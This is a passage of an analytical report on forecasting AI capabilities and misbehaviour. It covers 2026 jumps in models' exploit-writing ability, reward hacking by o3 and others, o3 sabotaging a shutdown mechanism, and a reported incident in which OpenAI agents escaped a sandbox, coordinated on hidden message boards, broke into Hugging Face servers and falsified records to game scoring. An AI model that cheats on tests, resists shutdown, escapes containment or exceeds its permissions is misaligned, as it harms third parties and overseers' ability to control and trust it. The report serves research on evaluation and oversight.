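The methods of Jones and Angell and colleagues apply only to a behaviour someone has already named and can recognise in an answer. OpenAI's simulation is less restricted because an automated audit also searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues say it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, but they ran this check afterwards and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. They conclude that no new kind occurs in more than about three replies in 100,000, assuming the audit notices every kind that appears at least ten times.

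The estimates also depend on real use resembling the sample. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their "deployment" queries from the same source, so they did not test what happens when attackers adapt or ordinary users change their habits. Such changes can be large. Within the lifetime of a single OpenAI model, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may have come from OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions during the same period.

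Those updates matter because a forecast applies to one version of a model. New instructions, further training or a new tool can change every elicitation probability, and with them the constants a and b. Users will also start asking a more capable model for things its predecessor could not do, and a sample of old conversations will contain few or no such requests.

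## The jump in hacking ability in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could turn software flaws into working attacks, known as exploits. Its predecessor almost entirely lacked this skill. Mythos Preview was so reliable at it that Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, for defensive use. The company says it did not explicitly train the model to write exploits.

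Hacking is a fair test of forecasting because researchers had already identified the danger, built tests for it and fitted trends to the results.

### What Anthropic found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partway another 29 times.

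Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes this test as 250 attempts on an out-of-date version of Firefox, without some of the browser's usual defences. Almost all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models after the researchers removed those flaws. In all, it could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one.

Another test used about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash a model could cause on a scale from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully updated programs.

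Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true of Opus 4.6 but a poor guide to the next model. Anthropic had some warning, since early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities. It held a 24-hour internal review before staff began to use an early version widely on 24 February. But Anthropic says it found the jump in hacking ability by testing the model.

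### A flaw that automated tools had missed

Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

Standard tools can detect this kind of memory error when it happens, so a missing oracle does not explain why fuzzers missed it. The line works on ordinary videos and fails only on a very unusual one, and code coverage does not guide a fuzzer towards such faults. A model that reads the code can work out which input would make the line fail.

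The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. Carlini and colleagues chose the flaw it found as an example, and they think the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The example shows that the model can find a flaw that fuzzers missed, but not that it would find more flaws than they do overall.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In 2026 it reported these results:

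| Month | Model | Test | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Expert challenges | 73% |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
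| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 runs |

**April.** In each expert challenge, a model has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, using at most 50 million tokens. No model could complete any of these challenges before April 2025. *The Last Ones*, a harder test, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

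In the tests described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI told the model to attack a network, gave it access and allowed it 100 million tokens. The network had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalise the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but it could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

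Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. A forecaster who counted only finished attacks would have seen no successes before Mythos Preview, and would have needed to count steps to see that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway on average.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on the same network, again with no defenders and up to 100 million tokens. It succeeded in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would show a rise at least that large nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed *Cooling Tower*, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before.

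According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the stronger version was the one Anthropic had given its partners on 7 April. AISI's first results therefore understated the hacking ability of a model that companies were already using.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also compares the results with earlier trends in the length of the longest tasks that models can complete 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens. AISI measures length by how long a human expert would take, and estimated 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised that to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

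Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI had expected progress, but not this fast, even though it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time only two months earlier. In May it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or part of a faster one.

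**December.** *Zero Energy* is a simulated company network with stronger security. Its designers did not plant a way in, so a model has to find one they overlooked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every run they completed, without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

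AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could get them to do. The network again had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Even so, Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

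GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a smaller difference between the two in tests of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real systems. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. The labels are only a rough guide to difficulty, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

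### Seven months ahead of trend

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 hacking tests into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A forecaster who had extended the trend would have expected a model this strong in about November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

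Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits a flaw. Epoch AI found much less clear evidence on how well Mythos Preview discovers flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so some of the rise may be due to more searching.

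Earlier models were also good at finding software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that Opus 4.6 had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Epoch AI cites a security company's claim that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, though recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one.

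Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. The result is hard to interpret because several AI tools had already searched curl, and its maintainers may have fixed most of the flaws that any model could find. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in discovery probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and identifying which flaws are serious.

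### Tests that had become too easy

Mythos Preview saturated almost all of Anthropic's hacking tests, meaning it scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish it from a better model. It succeeded in all ten attempts at each of 35 challenges from Cybench, a public test.

A perfect score sets a lower limit on an AI's ability but no upper limit. In the standard model of capability, the probability of success at a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the AI's ability and b is the task's difficulty. If a is 1, an AI whose ability is 10 units above the difficulty succeeds 99.995% of the time. An AI 20 units above it succeeds even more often, but both would almost certainly get 350 out of 350.

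This affected Anthropic's estimate of how far the model's general capability had departed from the earlier trend. Anthropic adapted a method from Epoch AI that uses the same kind of formula to place about 300 models and hundreds of tests on one scale. It then fitted two straight lines to its best models' scores over time and divided the slope of the later line by that of the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the change.

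Even the lowest figure is a marked acceleration, but the range is wide. The trend is based on only a few models, and most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score is very uncertain. Anthropic also warns that another reasonable choice of tests could make the model look stronger or weaker, and says it does not know whether the faster rate will continue.

GPT-5.5 appeared to match Mythos Preview on many hacking tests, which led some people to accuse Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI says the models appeared tied because some testers had used the weaker, early version of Mythos Preview and because several of the tests were nearly saturated.

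Harder tests soon followed. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that no public test of exploitation had been difficult enough when Anthropic announced the model. In May they reported results on two new ones, built from flaws that developers had already repaired:

- **ExploitBench** has 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview gained full control on 21 of them. No other model did so on any with the same software and limits.
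- **ExploitGym** has 898 flaws in a wider range of software. With a two-hour limit and some security protections turned off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Mythos Preview also reached the goal 69 more times through a flaw other than the intended one.

Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench later in the year.

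### Where the ability came from

Carlini and colleagues call the hacking skill "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They write that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

The rival explanation is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the model directly on security tasks. This is a conjecture from outside the company, based on circumstantial evidence. Security suits reinforcement learning because practice software is plentiful and checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one. Anthropic already had the systems to train models on programming tasks. Sudden gains in a single skill have often come from training aimed at that skill, as with contest mathematics.

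The gains also suggest targeted training, because they were very large in hacking, large in programming and smaller in most other areas. The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, called the model "tuned to particular things" and pointed out that it was no better at biology than its predecessor.

But uneven gains are weaker evidence than they look, because a moderate improvement at each step can cause a jump in success at a task with many steps. In AISI's April test, the number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22, while the share of attacks finished rose from none to three in ten. Saturation also makes gains uneven, since a model can't improve much on a test where its predecessor already scored well.

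GPT-5.5 reached a similar level soon after Claude Mythos. This could be because hacking skill is a by-product of general progress, which is increasingly AISI's view according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It could also be because both companies began training on security tasks at about the same time.

AISI's time estimates are similarly ambiguous. Before Mythos Preview, the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months implied by METR's results for general software tasks. This suggests that the two skills were improving together. But Mythos Preview far exceeded AISI's hacking trend, while adding it to METR's data shortened the doubling time only slightly, to 4 months. This difference looks more like the result of targeted training, although the two organisations use different tasks and models.

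Anthropic knows how it trained the model, so its statement deserves more weight than an inference from test scores. However, outsiders cannot check the statement, and the word "explicitly" does not rule out training that taught hacking indirectly. For example, a company might train a model to repair insecure code without meaning to teach it to attack that code. Comparing versions trained with and without security tasks would show much more reliably whether those tasks contributed to the model's hacking ability.

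### How the answer changes the forecast

If hacking ability is a by-product, any developer that makes its models much better at programming will probably make them better at hacking too, even without training them on security tasks. Forecasters could then use general measures of coding and reasoning as early signs of hacking ability, and developers would need to repeat their hacking tests after every large general improvement.

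Targeted training would make the jump harder for outsiders to predict, because its timing would depend on a company's private decision about what to train. The company itself would have good reason to expect it. The ability would then be intended, and the case would be better evidence about secrecy than about the unpredictability of search.

The two explanations also lead to different forecasts of how fast the ability will spread. If it comes from general capability, a rival needs a model that is about as strong overall, which is expensive to build. With targeted training, a rival may need only suitable practice tasks and a model it already has, so openly available models could catch up within about a year of the April announcement.

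In April, Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's security testing team, told Axios that Anthropic expected other companies to release models comparable to Mythos Preview in 6 to 18 months. GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview within weeks, but Epoch AI considers the version that partners received much better at exploitation. If a perfect score on ExploitBench is the standard, GPT-6 Astra surpassed that version within eight months, near the early end of Graham's range.

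AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at hacking, and later found smaller gaps. But those comparisons cover progress only up to February 2026, and AISI warns that they do not predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps that came afterwards.

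## Agents that cheat at their tasks: from early cases to the incidents of 2026

A model that can exploit flaws in software may also exploit flaws in the tests it is given. This is reward hacking, as when the boat-racing agent circled a lagoon for points. But that agent could not have known that its designers wanted a race, whereas a language model has usually read instructions that explain what its designers want.

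In September 2024, OpenAI described a hacking challenge it had given its o1-preview model. The target program failed to start, so the model could not do the task as set. Instead, it found a mistake in the test system's set-up and used that to get the answer.

In June 2025, METR reported that a later OpenAI model, o3, had cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (less than 1%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR suspected that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see their scoring code. When METR asked o3 whether such cheating was what the user had wanted, it answered no ten times out of ten. The cheating rates on the two sets differed so much that neither would have been a good forecast for a third set.

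Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found in 2025 that o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 7 of 100 runs, even though they had explicitly instructed it to allow the shutdown.

### Cheating that spreads to other misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic published evidence that learning to cheat on some tasks can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where the cheats worked.

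The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. Around the same time, it began to behave worse on tests unrelated to those tasks. For example, it cooperated with malicious users and hid its aims. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it sabotaged the tool in 12% of attempts. Standard safety training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversations, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent.

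In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the other misconduct did not appear. Two models that cheat equally often may therefore differ greatly in their other behaviour, depending on whether they learned that cheating was against the rules.

The researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks where those cheats worked, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect. But it gives developers a reason to treat a rise in cheating during training as a possible early sign of other misconduct.

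### METR's catalogue

By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and acted deceptively. In five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

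The incidents come from three sources:

- **METR's own tests** supplied 18. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review.
- **Public documents** supplied 24. Anthropic's reports on its models account for 21 of these, and a post by OpenAI for the other three.
- **Companies that took part in a METR assessment** supplied two, anonymously.

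The catalogue leaves out tests designed to provoke misconduct, which makes it a better guide to what agents do unprompted. But it can't show which company's models misbehave most. Anthropic's large share may mean only that it publishes more, and a company that published nothing would not appear among the public cases. Some public descriptions are too short to grade well. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not notice.

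No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in any of the 44 cases. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of them if developers applied it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large set of tests without such monitoring.

### The Hugging Face incident

The tests used ExploitGym, the set of 898 software flaws on which Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview. An agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it ran them with reduced safeguards. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment with no internet access.

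According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out of this environment, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

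Staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated without permission, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

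METR found that the instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. This contradicts some security experts, who said that the models had only done what OpenAI asked. Many agents also recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few refused to take part for that reason, and some argued against particular tactics.

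### A scoring rule that did not exist

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym would score them. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had found a way to work out the hidden text without exploiting anything. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a second check would reject any answer obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for a way to make their answers pass that check.

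OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers at the start and received full marks, so the attack did not improve their scores.

This makes prediction harder. A designer who wants to foresee how a search will cheat can examine the scoring rule for loopholes, as Lehman and colleagues advise. Here the designer would have found one, and might have predicted that agents would use it and stop. But the agents' behaviour depended on a mistaken belief about what the rule was.

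### What rose during training

After the incident, OpenAI searched the research model's training records for similar behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed beyond the limits of their tasks, for example by looking for hidden files or testing what their tools would let them do.

Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI told one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward, which made it more likely to try something similar. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but had no tool for setting it. The agent gained more control over its environment than OpenAI had intended, set the time and was also rewarded.

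The second trend was in unauthorised communication between agents. Its overall rate stayed roughly constant during the run, but the serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed this increase. Averages similarly hid the sabotage in Treutlein and colleagues' audit.

OpenAI believes the communication began as a side effect of training agents to work together. Its models learn to divide tasks and exchange messages through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool left notes in a shared system, often as reminders to themselves. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not the only agents there, and started to reply.

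If OpenAI is right, training that was meant to make agents cooperate also led them to cooperate where nobody wanted them to. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI does not report the obvious test, which is to train a similar model without the multi-agent tasks and see whether the communication still appears.

It is also unclear how useful these trends would have been as forecasts. OpenAI measured them after the incident, using monitors it had improved with lessons from the incident. Before July, someone would have had to decide that improvised messages between agents were worth counting. Rising curves would have suggested that the model was likely to leave its test environment, but not that it would attack another company.

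### Tasks that no model had solved

The strongest predictor was available before the tests began. None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. On these figures, the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one:

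(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

Many of these tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. That is more than the 22% that no model had solved, but the two figures could both be right because OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent obtained its answer.

The same thing had happened in May. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to get access by attacking an internal system. Four days later, another agent needed a file that was missing, and left the first known message asking other agents for help. OpenAI had not meant either task to be impossible.

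Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find the message board and take part. OpenAI wanted to measure the most the agents could do, so it had given some of them far larger budgets than its customers can use. A trial with small budgets, or with tasks that models usually solve, would therefore have made the behaviour look much rarer.

Even without an advanced theory of emergent behaviour, OpenAI could have identified which agents to watch most closely by listing the tasks that had no recorded solution. It could also have given those agents an acceptable way to stop. The company now says it is rewarding models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

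### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's two accounts mention several earlier signs.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym test but let it continue |
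| 4 July | Heavy use by agents takes a shared system offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after staff rebuild the system |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

OpenAI concedes that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals. The leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They treated the problem as a security fault and fixed it, but the agents still had the same tasks and tendency to look for help. The research model had been trained during the weeks when the first message board existed. When the tests resumed, its agents built another within about a day.

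OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on much of its training and internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company says the monitoring system it was using in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

That estimate may be right, but it describes a system OpenAI was using after the incident, which may be better than the one it had in July. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, staff received an alert, correctly linked it to agents using a shared system as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

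OpenAI also tested the effect of its ordinary safeguards. With the instructions and software that it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym tests fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This supports the distinction between capability and propensity, because when OpenAI removed the safeguards to measure what the models could do, it also changed what they were inclined to do.

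### Why single agents are a poor guide to a group

Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues assume that the answer to one query does not affect the answer to the next. This assumption no longer held once the agents could communicate.

Suppose 10,000 agents each have a one-in-10,000 chance of starting an attack. If they can't communicate, the expected number of attackers is one, and there is a 37% chance of none. If they can communicate, and most of them join any attack they hear about, the most likely outcomes are no attackers or thousands, and a developer can learn very little about either outcome from the average.

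The agents in July behaved more like the second group. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them soon took part, though some perhaps only briefly. They gave various reasons, including that the information would be useful to everyone and that they wanted to help their "peers".

Messages from other agents also weakened individual agents' objections. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it thought an action might cause unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. A test that gave the same choice to an agent working alone might have recorded a refusal.

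Working together may also have made the agents more capable. METR believes they reached several technical milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even in a very long run. It adds that this is hard to know without further experiments, and that much of the coordination may have been a distraction. Agents sometimes got in each other's way, and they never found a general way to fool the scoring, which was their main aim. Even so, measuring agents one at a time could understate what many of them can do together.

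### What the outside investigators could check

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research carried out the outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credit for the analysis. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning, which they estimate cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

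OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked. They also could not run the research model. The most useful evidence for prediction, including the rising trends and the link to multi-agent training, therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

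Many of the records were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR says they made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that their own agents had lied to them, but are not confident that they would have noticed any lies.

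The records were not fully reliable either, as about 7% contained false entries that agents had made on purpose. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they cannot rule out subtler false entries. The agents seem to have wanted to deceive the automatic scoring more than people. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes in a summary of the full report that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

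OpenAI could also remove confidential information before publication. METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed unless the text notes it. The investigators acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that they kept this in mind when wording and editing theirs, but they stand by their conclusions. The counts of agents and messages, and the description of what the agents did in those few days, are much better supported than any explanation of why the model was inclined to do it.

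### The wiki and the September disclosures

OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. Within days, outside researchers described another case.

In late August, a group that included Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. Reuters reports that they found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit. The site had previously received about 20 edits in ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents used it as a message board, and Fortune (2026) reports that they shared tips on cheating at evaluation tasks.

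OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode. It told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. If so, on two separate occasions OpenAI's agents started sharing ways to cheat, which makes it harder to regard this part of the July incident as a rare accident. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes further cases, which the researchers also think were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

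The problem also appeared at other companies and in tests run by outside organisations. METR notes that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a group of Google DeepMind agents that began to cheat while solving mathematical problems. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside organisations testing its models had seen them go beyond the tests' intended limits.

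On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) describes some of them. One agent had used code to work out an answer but needed an online source to cite, so it put a file on the public internet without asking the user. An unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its usual constraints. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol told itself to invent missing data.

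OpenAI found all six during training or testing, and its new process for reporting such cases is voluntary. Outsiders can therefore learn from the reports what kinds of misconduct are possible, but not how common they are. The wiki incident, which OpenAI disclosed only after people outside the company had found it, also shows why METR was right to warn that its catalogue might lack serious cases.

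### Testing the rules that conflict

Yoav Hollander spent several decades testing computer chips and self-driving vehicles and helped develop a method called coverage-driven verification. In July 2026 he applied its ideas to another OpenAI incident, which the company had disclosed on 20 July.

OpenAI asked an internal model to work on a public challenge in training language models quickly, and told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The challenge's documentation said to submit results on GitHub, a public website for code. The model left its test environment and posted them on GitHub.

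Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, the company's explicit instruction should have outranked the documentation, and the model should have asked before doing something publicly that it could not undo. Hollander was struck that OpenAI's account of the incident did not mention the Model Spec. When engineers investigate a failure in a safety-critical product, they normally ask which requirement the product violated and why the tests for that requirement missed the problem.

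Hollander then examined OpenAI's published tests for the Model Spec. He found 47 test prompts for the general rule about whose instructions take priority, but none for the clause that mattered in this case, which covers instructions in material that a user has asked the model to work with. He also found none for the clauses on controlling side effects or on checking with the user before an irreversible step. He concludes that the tests concentrate on clear rules and leave out the ones that are hard to apply.

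If a model passes all 47 prompts, its failure rate on similar prompts is probably below about 6%, by the rule of three. This result puts no limit on its failure rate when two instructions conflict. But Hollander could examine only the public tests. OpenAI says it also uses internal tests to measure how its models behave as agents, and these may cover the missing clauses.

OpenAI checked its new safeguards by replaying situations where the model had misbehaved. Coverage-driven verification would instead start by listing the ways such situations can vary. Hollander suggests four: where an instruction comes from, what kind of conflict it creates, whether the action can be undone, and how far into the task the conflict arises. Testers would then generate random scenarios for every combination, check each result against an independent standard, and see which combinations fail most often or have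 too few tests.

Three sources of instructions, two levels of reversibility and three stages of a task give 18 combinations for each kind of conflict. If 300 random tests of one combination reveal no failures, the failure rate for that combination is probably below 1%. Covering all 18 takes 5,400 tests, which is feasible for an automated system. The results would show where a model is weak, which a single average would not. Developers could also repeat the tests after further training to see whether a fix had lasted.

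The approach depends on listing the right variations. Testers who had not considered messages from other agents would have covered every combination on their list and still missed the main influence on the agents in July. Research on neuron coverage shows that a coverage measure can look sensible without leading testers to more faults, and Hollander does not present evidence that this one would do better. He acknowledges that the approach does not deal with a model that deliberately tries to defeat the tests, and is less useful for keeping agents contained.

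People also disagree about what such tests should lead to. One of OpenAI's fixes was to train the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* welcomes this and praises OpenAI for pausing its use of the model and disclosing the incident. But it argues that the problem is deeper if models will get round their restrictions whenever that helps them finish a task. Such a model might remember an instruction perfectly and still ignore it.

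Hollander recommends using models' written reasoning to identify which variations matter, since it often shows what a model treats as an obstacle and how it justifies breaking a rule. He warns that developers may not have this source for long. Fortune reports that OpenAI has already found that the reasoning of its newer Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

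## Deciding before release: thresholds, safety margins and forecasts

Developers must decide whether to train, use and release a model while still uncertain what it can do. The leading companies handle this with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. A company writes down its thresholds in advance and tests its models against them. If a model reaches one, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back.

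### Linking tests to decisions

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued for this kind of testing. It separated tests of dangerous capability from tests of the propensity to do harm, which it called alignment evaluations, and tied the tests to decisions about training, release and security. A few such tests already existed. For example, the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4's ability to spread and sustain itself without human help.

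"Model evaluation for extreme risks" offers a rule of thumb: developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals. Extreme harm means something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The rule relies on capability because a model's propensity to cause harm is harder to establish. Developers would have to show that the model behaves well in a very wide range of situations, including some that testers cannot foresee.

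Before training a new model, developers test earlier models and small experimental ones to forecast what the new model will be able to do. They repeat the tests during training, and if the results are worrying they can pause, change the training or settle for a weaker model. The tests should range widely in difficulty, so that researchers can see a model approaching a threshold. Shevlane and colleagues conceded that forecasting becomes much harder when an ability appears only in larger models.

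### The companies' thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. The third threshold applies to models with enough access and skill to carry out seriously damaging sabotage, and the fourth to models that automate research. The policy has no separate threshold for hacking, the skill that led Anthropic to restrict the release of Mythos Preview.

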